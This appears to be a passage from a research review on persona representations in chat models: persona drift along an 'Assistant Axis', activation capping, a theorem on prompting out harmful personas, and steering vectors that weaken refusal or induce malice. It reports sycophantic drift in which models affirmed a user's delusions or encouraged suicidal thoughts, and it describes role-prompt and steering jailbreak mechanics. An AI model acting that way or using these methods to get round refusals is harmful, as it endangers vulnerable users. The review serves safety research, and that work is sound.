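Squaring those correlations shows that position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The character the model was playing also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Activations near the Assistant end very rarely preceded a harmful answer. Distance from the Assistant therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible without determining whether it occurs.

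### Who seems to be asking

Earlier work changed the user's apparent character instead of the model's. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, gave Llama 2 13B Chat harmful requests that another model had reworded to make the harm less obvious. The chat model answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them. The researchers then added statements in which the user claimed to be, for example, altruistic, law-abiding, selfish or power-seeking.

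Most of the antisocial descriptions made the model answer less often. Of the favourable ones, only "curious" significantly increased how often it answered. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model treats self-praise as a sign that a user is untrustworthy. But the descriptions also tended to make it refuse harmless requests, so they may simply have made it more cautious. Steering the model's internal representation of the user had larger effects than describing the user in words.

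Human raters agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between user types mean little. Still, the study is an early sign that refusal depends on both the request and the rest of the situation the prompt implies, including who is asking.

### Drift without hostile intent

The prompts in these experiments were designed to change the model's persona. To see whether ordinary conversation could also change it, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pairing of simulated user and chat model, they ran 100 conversations in each of four areas and tracked the chat model's position on the Assistant Axis.

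Coding and writing conversations kept the models within the Assistant's usual range. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three chat models well away from it, whichever model played the user. Models stayed near the Assistant when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. They moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, demanded that the model describe its inner experience or asked for a particular literary voice.

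The latest user message predicted the model's next position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but poorly predicted how far the model moved from its previous position (0.10). These results suggest that the change is less gradual than the term "persona drift" implies. A model can also return to the Assistant range quickly. In one conversation, Qwen consistently gave unethical information after a role prompt made it an insider-trading broker. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

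Some of the conversations that drifted ended in harmful responses. Qwen told a simulated user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were not losing touch with reality, although the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. Llama began by offering careful support to a user in distress and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. Both models were agreeing with the user and claiming a special bond, which looks closer to extreme sycophancy than to malice. Neither user had asked for harm, so this was not harmful compliance in the usual sense.

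The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often such failures happen. The correlation with harmful answers does not give a rate either, because it comes from the experiment with assigned roles. The researchers did not test whether the model was more likely to answer harmful questions after a therapy-like conversation.

A study of much longer sessions complicates the result for coding. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and a coding agent, some with thousands of steps. To leave the original session undisturbed, they copied it at several points and used the copy to ask the model a question about itself, such as its favourite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

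In the main test, 23 models continued from one long session. A judge rated how Assistant-like each answer was on a scale from 0 to 3, and 17 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. Many stated personal preferences more readily. The change was present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Qwen3-32B showed the effect in all 57 sessions, although Lu and colleagues had found its coding conversations stable.

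The two studies do not contradict each other, because one measured activations during short coding conversations and the other measured tone when the subject changed after a long session. Naming Python as its favourite language does not make a model malicious. When Ding and colleagues had five judges score answers from the larger set of sessions, the judges disagreed on whether the average change in tone was positive or negative.

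Models can also drift towards their default persona during a long conversation, so length alone does not weaken it. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models in 100-turn conversations after prompting them to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic personas became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, approaching each model's normal behaviour.

### Activation capping

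Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model near its default persona. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every activation, whereas their method, activation capping, acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\;0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto $v$, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the projection to $\tau$. Otherwise the minimum is zero and the activation stays the same.

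In a toy network with two-dimensional activations, let $v$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $\tau$ = 6. An activation of (2, 5) has a projection of 4.6 onto $v$, which is 1.4 below $\tau$. Capping adds 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6), giving (3.12, 5.84), which has a projection of 6. An activation of (6, 4) is unchanged because its projection, 7.2, is already above $\tau$.

The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which was close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they applied capping to replays of the conversations about delusion and suicide, Qwen encouraged healthier behaviour and Llama recognised the user's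 distress.

A 60% cut still leaves many harmful answers, since a starting rate of 65% to 89% falls only to between 26% and 35%. The researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on the same kinds of test, so the improvement may be smaller on new prompts. Capping can help a company protect its own users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

The result also supports the idea that the Assistant persona contributes to safety, since keeping activations near it prevented many harmful answers. The remaining harmful answers occurred while activations were within the permitted range, which fits the finding that distance from the Assistant explains only part of the harm.

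### The argument that any remaining persona can be prompted out

Even before these experiments, there was a theoretical reason to expect prompts to defeat safety training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ is the badly behaved component, $P_+$ is the well-behaved component, and $\alpha$ is the share of $P_-$ before any prompt. A prompt changes that share by Bayes' rule, just as training examples change the odds between characters in the persona selection model.

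Suppose a model is a mixture of two characters, one malicious and one kind, and training has reduced the malicious character's share to one in a million. If each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the malicious character as under the kind one, the malicious character's share rises to 0.1% after three sentences, 50% after six and 99% after eight. If training made that character another thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only three more sentences to have the same effect.

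Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how strongly an average sentence from the bad component distinguishes that component from the good one, and $\epsilon$ sets how closely the prompted model must match the bad component's behaviour. In the example, $\beta$ is $\log 10$, or 2.3, so with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 the formula gives 7.6 sentences.

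A harmful persona is harder to bring out in a conversation than with a single prompt, because the model's own replies also count as evidence about which persona is speaking. Suppose the odds of the malicious persona start at about one in a million. Each malicious message multiplies them by ten, but each harmless reply is five times as likely to come from the kind persona. Each exchange then only doubles the odds, so the malicious persona takes about 20 exchanges to reach a probability of 50%. Generating several answers and choosing the best one also makes the required prompt longer, but the added length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

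For Llama 2 models and two behaviours, the researchers estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\epsilon$ still at 0.1, these figures imply prompts of roughly one to seven sentences. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, about three sentences were enough, close to their prediction for that model. They estimated that $\beta$ was one-fifth as large in the pretrained model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and so easier to select with a prompt.

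### How well the assumptions hold

For this theorem to show that prompts can bring out a behaviour, the behaviour's probability must be above zero, the bad component must keep behaving badly whatever text comes before it, and the text it produces must keep distinguishing it from the good component. People often summarise the argument as if the first condition were enough.

A behaviour can be possible without meeting the first condition. For example, a model might give a cruel answer once in a million times purely by chance, with no lasting character behind it. Neither a cruel sentence in its answer nor a prompt full of cruelty would then make its next sentence more likely to be cruel. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on whether real models contain something like persistent personas.

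Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to show the bad behaviour and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. Fine-tuning may have created the component, so the copy is not proof that the original model already contained it. But prompts written by the copy did change the original model's behaviour much as the theory predicted. The behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are milder than a general readiness to harm people.

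The second condition fails when a harmless character would produce or receive the same text. Suppose an analyst who discusses malicious examples has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and the malicious character one in a million. If the examples are equally likely with either character, the analyst remains a thousand times more probable however many examples the prompt contains. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a result of this kind. Examples of narrow harmful answers produced much more broad misalignment in susceptible models when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect also depended on who had supposedly written the messages, so the same harmful text can be stronger or weaker evidence for a harmful character depending on its context.

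A further question is whether evidence really adds up as Bayes' rule predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic ones. They placed examples of in-character answers before a new yes-or-no question and measured the probability that the model would also answer in character. Without steering, their formula for the log odds is

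$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-a}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ reflects the persona's initial probability and $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence. If the examples counted as independent evidence, $a$ would be zero. In practice each new example added less than the one before, so $a$ was positive.

With invented values of $b$ = −6, $\gamma$ = 1 and $a$ = 0.5, the persona's probability is 0.2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. If the evidence were independent, it would reach 50% with only six examples. The slower growth only delays the change, most of which still happens over a fairly narrow range. A model can therefore look safe with short prompts and behave very differently with longer ones.

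The fitted formula predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. However, the test only measured whether the model would endorse statements. The model could not succeed by repeating one word, because half of the in-character answers were "yes" and half were "no". But it might have learnt to pick the less decent answer without taking on a character that would treat a user cruelly. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts may be less predictable.

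*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides more evidence of updating. Its experiment gave a model a role-played answer one token at a time, with either the original role prompt or a prompt for an ordinary assistant. At first, the model assigned the text a lower probability under the assistant prompt than under the role prompt, but the difference shrank as the answer went on. This is what one would expect if the model began with the Assistant as its main hypothesis and gradually abandoned it, though the paper calls its Bayesian reading speculative.

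The mixture picture can also be used to test whether post-training removed a behaviour or only made it less likely. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to how the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B behaved as the number of harmful examples in the prompt increased. Post-training had lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples, which suggests that the behaviour was suppressed rather than removed.

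Experiments by Arora and colleagues on small artificial models suggest that examples in a prompt may not always bring back behaviour that fine-tuning has suppressed. They trained models on text from five known sources and then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the probability the models initially gave each source. Much more fine-tuning could also stop examples from making the models imitate the other sources again, although larger models needed more of it. This fine-tuning was sometimes as extensive as the pretraining, which is far from normal practice. The researchers also found that curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data about as well as Bayesian ones, so a good fit does not prove that a model is doing Bayesian inference.

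Wolf and colleagues' theorem is best read as a warning that making a persistent harmful persona rarer gives only limited protection if the persona remains and some text clearly indicates it. The role-prompt results show that harmful compliance often meets these conditions. There is less evidence for malice that continues when the user asks for nothing harmful.

### Playing a villain on request

One might expect a model that gives harmful answers in a role to be a convincing villain. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to act 800 characters from existing stories, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model that it was an actor and described the character and the scene. A judge then deducted points for anything out of character, with each slip costing between one and five points. The score was

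$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total deduction, $D_m$ the largest single deduction and $T$ the number of turns the character spoke.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfishness as well as outright malice. They often replaced manipulation with open aggression. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model, wrote a shouting match with physical threats. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model with the highest villain score (2.96), wrote a guarded exchange of hints and provocations. Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not help.

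The overall gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is modest, equal to about one extra deduction point per character, or a single minor slip. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, but they did not test any model before and after it. Another possible explanation is that subtle deceit is harder to write than kindness. The paper's results for individual traits are also mixed, since loyal characters lost more points on average than cruel ones at both of the lower moral levels.

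In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison for one model. They first found that five open-weight models played immoral characters worse than moral ones, but that a character being famous or newly invented made little difference. They then compared two checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B in scenes with three characters, counting a cast as immoral if at least two of the characters were immoral.

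| Checkpoint | Fidelity to character: moral / immoral cast | Overall score: moral / immoral cast |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.88 / 13.44 | 19.70 / 15.37 |
| After DPO | 16.67 / 7.01 | 25.42 / 17.79 |

DPO improved the overall score for both kinds of cast, because the scenes became better as stories. But fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. The gap in overall score widened from 4.33 to 7.63 points, and later reinforcement learning did not close it. This agrees with the steering results for the smaller OLMo 3, where most of the suppression of evil also came with DPO, and extends them to stories in which the user openly asks for an immoral character.

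The lost fidelity seems recoverable without training. In two other models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, Jun and colleagues compared the next-word predictions for a full character profile with those for a version without most of its immoral parts, then amplified the difference. Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral. The method can only strengthen a model's existing response to the profile, so the models still represented what the villains would do but gave it too little weight. Even after the change, a safety classifier flagged fewer than 0.7% of the villains' lines, so portraying villains more faithfully did not add much harmful content.

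Models can portray villains weakly yet still give harmful answers at high rates under role prompts, because the two tests measure different things. An answer to a harmful question counts as harmful if it contains the requested help, even when the character is flat, whereas a convincing villain needs consistent motives, deceit and self-interest but may never give any dangerous information. Models also differ in how much they comply. Most of those in the villain tests accepted the role but softened it, while gpt-oss-20b refused even to write the examples needed for an evil persona vector.

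## Changing activations directly

Activation capping keeps a model near its Assistant persona, but researchers have also used steering to push chat models towards malice or away from refusal. It is hard to tell whether this steering activated a particular persona or disrupted the network, because many kinds of disruption make a model stop refusing.

### An evil direction from a fine-tuned relative

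gpt-oss-20b would not write the malicious examples needed for an evil vector, so Zeng and colleagues used a publicly available fine-tuned version that puts finishing a task ahead of honesty and consent. This version's answers had an average evil score of 55.6 under malicious instructions and 3.8 under the opposite ones. When they added the resulting vector to the original model's activations, that model's evil score reached 61.6.

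This was the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so most settings had less effect. The answers also varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 44.4. For scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of $m$, the largest possible standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{m(100-m)} = \sqrt{61.6 \times 38.4} \approx 48.6$$

A value this close to the limit means that most answers scored near 0 or near 100. The steered model was therefore extremely malicious in about three out of five answers and almost normal in most of the others.

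Some of the remaining refusals began in the model's written reasoning, where it identified that it was heading towards harmful content and returned to following its policy. The model had learnt this behaviour through deliberative alignment, and the behaviour partly survived even when the researchers changed its activations at every token. Zeng and colleagues base this explanation on reading the outputs and did not test whether the refusals would disappear without the reasoning.

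A vector borrowed from a fine-tuned relative is weaker evidence of latent malice than one computed from the model's own answers. Fine-tuning may have taught the relative new ways to be malicious, and the vector may carry these into the original model. However, the vector is the difference between two sets of answers from the same fine-tuned model, so any change that affected both sets equally cancels out. It is also only a few thousand numbers, which can't contain the answers themselves. The unmodified layers of gpt-oss-20b had to turn it into malicious text, so the model already had that capacity, but this is weaker evidence that it has a suppressed evil persona of its own.

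Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a better-controlled transfer with Qwen2.5-32B. They took a direction associated with emergent misalignment from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but specific to this direction, which suggests that pretraining gave both models something that responds to it.

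A steering vector can also be computed from how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and gave the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts. They then added the difference between the two models' activations to the original model. That model had given almost no coherent harmful answers on two benchmarks, but now gave them in all 16 of the benchmarks' categories, and at a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned model.

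Cao and colleagues multiplied the difference before adding it, which pushed the activations further than fine-tuning had moved them, so this result does not show that steering is inherently more dangerous than fine-tuning. The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the experiment mainly measures harmful compliance, despite the paper's title. Because the vector captures what fine-tuning changed, the result is weak evidence that harmful behaviour was already latent in the original model.

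### Steering towards compliance

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a "compliant" persona. They computed the steering vector by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to refuse, evade or withhold. They then gave the models 313 harmful requests and sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers, and a remainder they called degenerate.

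| Intervention | Llama: refused / harmful / degenerate | Qwen: refused / harmful / degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% / 1.0% / 1.6% | 69.0% / 5.1% / 25.9% |
| Compliance vector added | 1.6% / 42.2% / 56.2% | 31.9% / 30.0% / 38.0% |
| Direction also removed at the same layer | 96.8% / 1.6% / 1.6% | 67.1% / 6.4% / 26.5% |
| Direction also removed two layers later | 85.9% / 10.2% / 3.8% | 75.7% / 12.8% / 11.5% |
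| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% / 44.4% / 54.0% | 32.3% / 30.4% / 37.4% |

Steering almost abolished refusal in Llama, but more than half of the resulting answers were classified as degenerate. Zhong and Li describe such answers as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the category covers any answer that contains no listed refusal phrase and that neither of two safety classifiers flagged. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers fell into this category, and a working chat model would not plausibly produce that much gibberish. Some of these answers were probably cautious replies in unusual wording. The steered models remained fully coherent on 50 harmless questions.

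The harmful category is also uncertain, because a model can stop refusing and still give little harmful help. When the researchers added both the compliance vector and, at an earlier layer, a refusal direction to Llama, the classifiers put 95.8% of the answers in the harmful category. Yet another judge gave those answers an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 for useful harmful information. The average was 0.61 with the compliance vector alone.

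The most striking result is the return of refusals from 1.6% to 96.8%, which Zhong and Li take as strong evidence that persona controls whether a model expresses a refusal. But they removed the direction at the same layer where they had just added it. If $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, the combined operation is

$$(h+\alpha v) - \langle h+\alpha v,\hat v\rangle\hat v = h - \langle h,\hat v\rangle\hat v$$

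Removing the direction cancels the added vector completely, whatever its strength. In the toy network with $v$ = (3, 4), steering moves an activation from (4, 3) to (5.5, 5). Removing the direction then gives (1.12, −0.84), the same result as without steering. The recovery to 96.8% therefore mainly shows that refusals return when the researchers undo the steering.

Removing the direction two layers later is a fairer test, because the layers in between have already processed the added compliance vector. Refusals in Llama still recovered to 85.9%, so most of the steering effect depended on the vector still being present after that point. The comparison with removing a random direction adds little, since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the compliance vector and removing it leaves that vector almost intact. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have been a more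 useful control, but Zhong and Li did not do this.

They also report that removing the direction works only within a narrow band of late layers, and conclude that this is where persona controls refusal. But this pattern could also result from where they added the vector. Removing the direction before that point can't cancel a vector added afterwards, and removing it much later leaves in place the changes that other layers have already made. A better way to find where persona normally acts would be to weaken refusal with a role prompt, without adding a vector, and see where removing the direction restores refusal.

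Zhong and Li also tested character more directly, using four pairs of opposing traits, including evil and nurturing, and callous and supportive. Steering towards the antisocial traits made answers more hostile, and steering towards the prosocial ones made them more emotionally attentive. Answers generally stayed coherent where these effects appeared. This is better evidence about persona than the refusal results, because stopping a model from refusing should not by itself make its answers hostile.

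### Personas under prompting and steering

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and steering on the same 25 personas, defined by their levels of the Big Five traits. These included a neutral persona and four based on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. One method described the persona in a system prompt, another added five harmless sample exchanges in character, and the third steered the model. The researchers tested four models with about 380 harmful requests on eight topics. Including repeated runs for the prompting methods, this came to 5,568 combinations. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers.

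| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method for Llama, yet on average it had almost no effect on Gemma or the larger Qwen model. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety mechanisms of these two models are robust to steering. The steering may instead have been too weak, because the researchers used vectors of the same length in every model, although the typical size of activations differs between models. Zhong and Li's compliance vector, for example, was more than seven times as long in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama at the same layer. Llama was the only model for which Li and colleagues matched the strength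 of steering to that of prompting.

When a prompt told Llama to be organised, thorough and kind, it gave unsafe answers 3.7% of the time. Steering it towards the same two traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness, raised the rate to 81.8%, the highest for any persona, so testing only with prompts would have missed the worst case. For a careless persona, the rate was lower under steering (29.5%) than under prompting (41.4%).

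Across all 24 non-neutral personas, however, the ranking did not simply reverse. The rank correlation between prompting and steering was −0.37 in Llama, which is not significant at the 5% level, and +0.24 in Gemma. Li and colleagues have good evidence that some personas change places in the ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking as a whole reverses.

Their results for single traits in Llama suggest that much of the damage was not specific to any persona:

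| Trait | High level: prompt / steering | Low level: prompt / steering |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% / 81.0% | 10.8% / 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% / 77.2% | 41.4% / 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% / 48.0% | 20.9% / 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% / 72.3% | 11.3% / 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% / 8.7% | 5.9% / 62.5% |

To steer towards a low level of a trait, the researchers reversed the vector for a high level. All ten pushes raised the unsafe rate above the neutral 3.3%. If a vector worked only by moving the model towards or away from refusal, one of its two directions should have made the model safer. Moving Llama's activations far enough in almost any of these directions seems to weaken refusal, by an amount that depends on the trait.

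Personas with several traits were also steered more strongly, because the researchers added the trait vectors. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1.41. In Llama, steering produced an average of 52.8% unsafe answers for single-trait personas and 68.3% for multi-trait ones. The extra length may help explain why the conscientious and agreeable persona had the highest unsafe rate, though conscientiousness alone reached 77.2%.

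Li and colleagues explain the difference between traits by comparing their vectors with a refusal direction. In Llama, conscientiousness pointed most strongly away from refusal, with cosine similarities between −0.13 and −0.22. Only neuroticism pointed towards refusal. This fits the results for single traits and makes some intuitive sense, since a dutiful character might want to complete any task and an anxious one might hesitate. But the alignments are weak, and Li and colleagues limit the explanation to Llama.

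They also checked whether steering had produced a stronger persona than prompting. A judge rated how strongly Llama expressed the intended traits in answers to everyday questions. Of the steering strengths tested, the one used in the main experiment matched prompting most closely. At lower strengths, the ranking of five selected personas still reversed, even when steering was less dangerous overall than prompting. The unsafe answers from the conscientious and agreeable persona were coherent and on topic.

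Steering and prompting produced matching visible personalities in Llama, but very different internal states. Steering moved the activations three to five times as far from their normal values as prompting did. At the layers most relevant to safety, activations under the two prompting methods had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, while prompted and steered activations had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20. Llama's behaviour under steering is therefore much less informative about how the model would behave in an ordinary conversation, though it is relevant to anyone who can alter an open-weight model.

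Steering also affected two reasoning models very differently. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the conscientious and agreeable persona again had the highest unsafe rate, at 60.0%. QwQ-32B's unsafe rate averaged 9.3% and differed little between personas. A simple search for key phrases found that QwQ recalled rules and corrected itself more often in its reasoning. This resembles the refusals that returned in gpt-oss-20b, although counting phrases can't show that the reasoning caused the safer answers.

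### When removing "evil" makes a model worse

In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues studied emergent misalignment using personality vectors, including one for evil. Removing the evil direction raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it reduced misalignment to less than 3%. One would expect the opposite if more of the direction always meant more malice.

Aneja and colleagues interpret the direction as representing social valence, roughly a scale from bad to good conduct towards others, with "evil" as a label for one end. A model could use such a direction to recognise and avoid malice as well as to express it. On this reading, removing the direction would take away information the model needs to behave well, and amplifying it would make the difference between good and bad conduct clearer.

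Another possible explanation is that removing a direction sets an activation's projection onto it to zero, which is different from moving the activation towards kindness. In the toy network, the average projection onto the evil vector was 4.2 for kind answers and 9.2 for malicious ones, so removal would move both to 0, below the kind average. If the averages were instead −6 for kind answers and −1 for malicious ones, the vector would still point from kind to malicious, but removal would move every answer to 0, above the malicious average.

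Amplifying an "evil" direction can also have the opposite of the expected effect. If the projection is −6, adding an evil vector of length 4 would move it to −2, closer to the malicious answers, whereas doubling the projection would move it to −12, further away. Multiplying the existing component could therefore make a model with negative projections safer. The direction of the effect depends on the exact operation and on where zero falls, as well as on what the vector represents.

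Other experiments also suggest that harmful and protective functions can be hard to separate. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* distinguishes features that drive misalignment, such as the misaligned personas in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from features that protect against it. A vector that contrasts evil answers with kind ones could contain both types of feature, so removing it might remove protection against misalignment as well as a cause of it.

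Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a misalignment direction from a fine-tuned model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering Qwen2.5-32B away from the direction during fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%, and doing the same with the 7B version raised it from about 24% to 50%. Steering with matched random directions did not increase misalignment in either model. The models may have compensated for the steering by learning the harmful behaviour more strongly.

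The *Intrinsic Guardrails* result concerns models that narrow fine-tuning can corrupt, so it does not show that removing one direction would make an ordinary chat model malicious. Aneja and colleagues also found that the arrangement of personality directions stays stable when fine-tuning corrupts a model, and that vectors from the original model still work in the corrupted one. This makes it more plausible that Zeng and colleagues' transfer from a fine-tuned model to the original gpt-oss-20b is evidence about the original, though the two studies used different fine-tuned models.

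### What random directions do

For malice, controls with random vectors of the same length suggest that a vector's direction matters a great deal. Random vectors had almost no effect on evil scores in the pretrained checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, they produced fewer than half as many misaligned answers as the transplanted direction. Zeng and colleagues did not run this control for gpt-oss-20b.

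Refusal is easier to disturb. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors made models comply with harmful requests more often. Vectors meant for harmless purposes can have the same effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple prompt attacks raised it to 80%.

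*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports similar damage from vectors meant to make a model more compliant with ordinary requests or better at producing output in a particular data format. These vectors made answers less likely to start with a refusal phrase, and made the activations for harmful prompts more like those for harmless ones. Because ordinary safety training works mainly through the first few words, a small shift there can change the whole answer. Such experiments show that harmful compliance is latent and easy to release, but they are not evidence that a malicious persona is responsible.

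Steering vectors can reduce safety partly because they overlap with the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes earlier work in which this overlap predicted how much a vector would reduce safety, although removing the overlap did not fully restore it. Its method therefore learns a separate direction that accounts for the damage and removes that direction from the steering vector, to try to keep the intended effect. If the safety loss can be separated from the trait, refusal rates are a poor measure of how well steering has produced a persona.

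A random control is also informative only if the answers remain readable. Cao and colleagues count a harmful answer only if its coherence score is above 50. As they strengthened the steering, the harmful rate first rose, then fell as the text became incoherent. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, where the careless persona's unsafe rate was 33.8% in a small check at moderate strength but 9.4% in the main test at higher strength. They suggest that the stronger steering produced garbled text or triggered refusals. A low harmful rate under strong steering can therefore result from damage to the model's output rather than from safe behaviour.

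Questions that don't ask for harm are better tests of character. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) amplified features associated with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in Llama-3.3-70B, then tested the model's empathy, moral reasoning, deception and behaviour in new scenarios. The model became more exploitative but not more deceptive. Even amplifying specifically antisocial features may therefore produce only some of the traits people expect in a villain.

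### Why steering vectors are not unique

Suppose a study has good controls and its steered answers are coherent and malicious. Its vector may still not be the model's own representation of evil. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, they approximate the change in the model's output scores as

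$$o(h+\alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$ describes how strongly each output score responds to each activation. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, adding it to $v$ does not change the output, because $J(v+v_0) = Jv$. The same is true of any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors produce the same output as $v$.

For instance, suppose the output of a toy network depends only on the sum of its two activations, so $J$ = (1, 1). Adding the vector (3, 4) raises the sum by 7, and so does adding (8, −1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.50, but nobody could tell from the text which one was added.

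The proof applies only to small pushes, while many steering experiments use large ones. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one answer may affect another. The proof would rule out every test only if $v_0$ had no effect on the answer to any prompt, and it does not establish that such a direction exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five mild traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector usually changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations. This is less surprising if the steering vector was much longer, because the addition would hardly have changed its direction. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the effects differed by less than 0.27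 standard deviations. This could mean that the vectors were equivalent, or that neither had much effect.

Because different vectors can produce the same text, conclusions drawn from the angles between them are weaker. The evidence that a model can produce malicious text is unaffected, since every equivalent vector would produce that text. Zhong and Li argue that their compliance vector does not simply cancel refusal, because its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama. But a vector can contain large components that have no effect on the output and bring this similarity closer to zero. A weak overlap can also matter if the added vector is large. With a similarity of −0.18, adding a vector of length 30 moves the activation 5.4 units against the refusal direction, enough to cancel a refusal signal of 5.

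## Fine-tuning that brings back harmful behaviour

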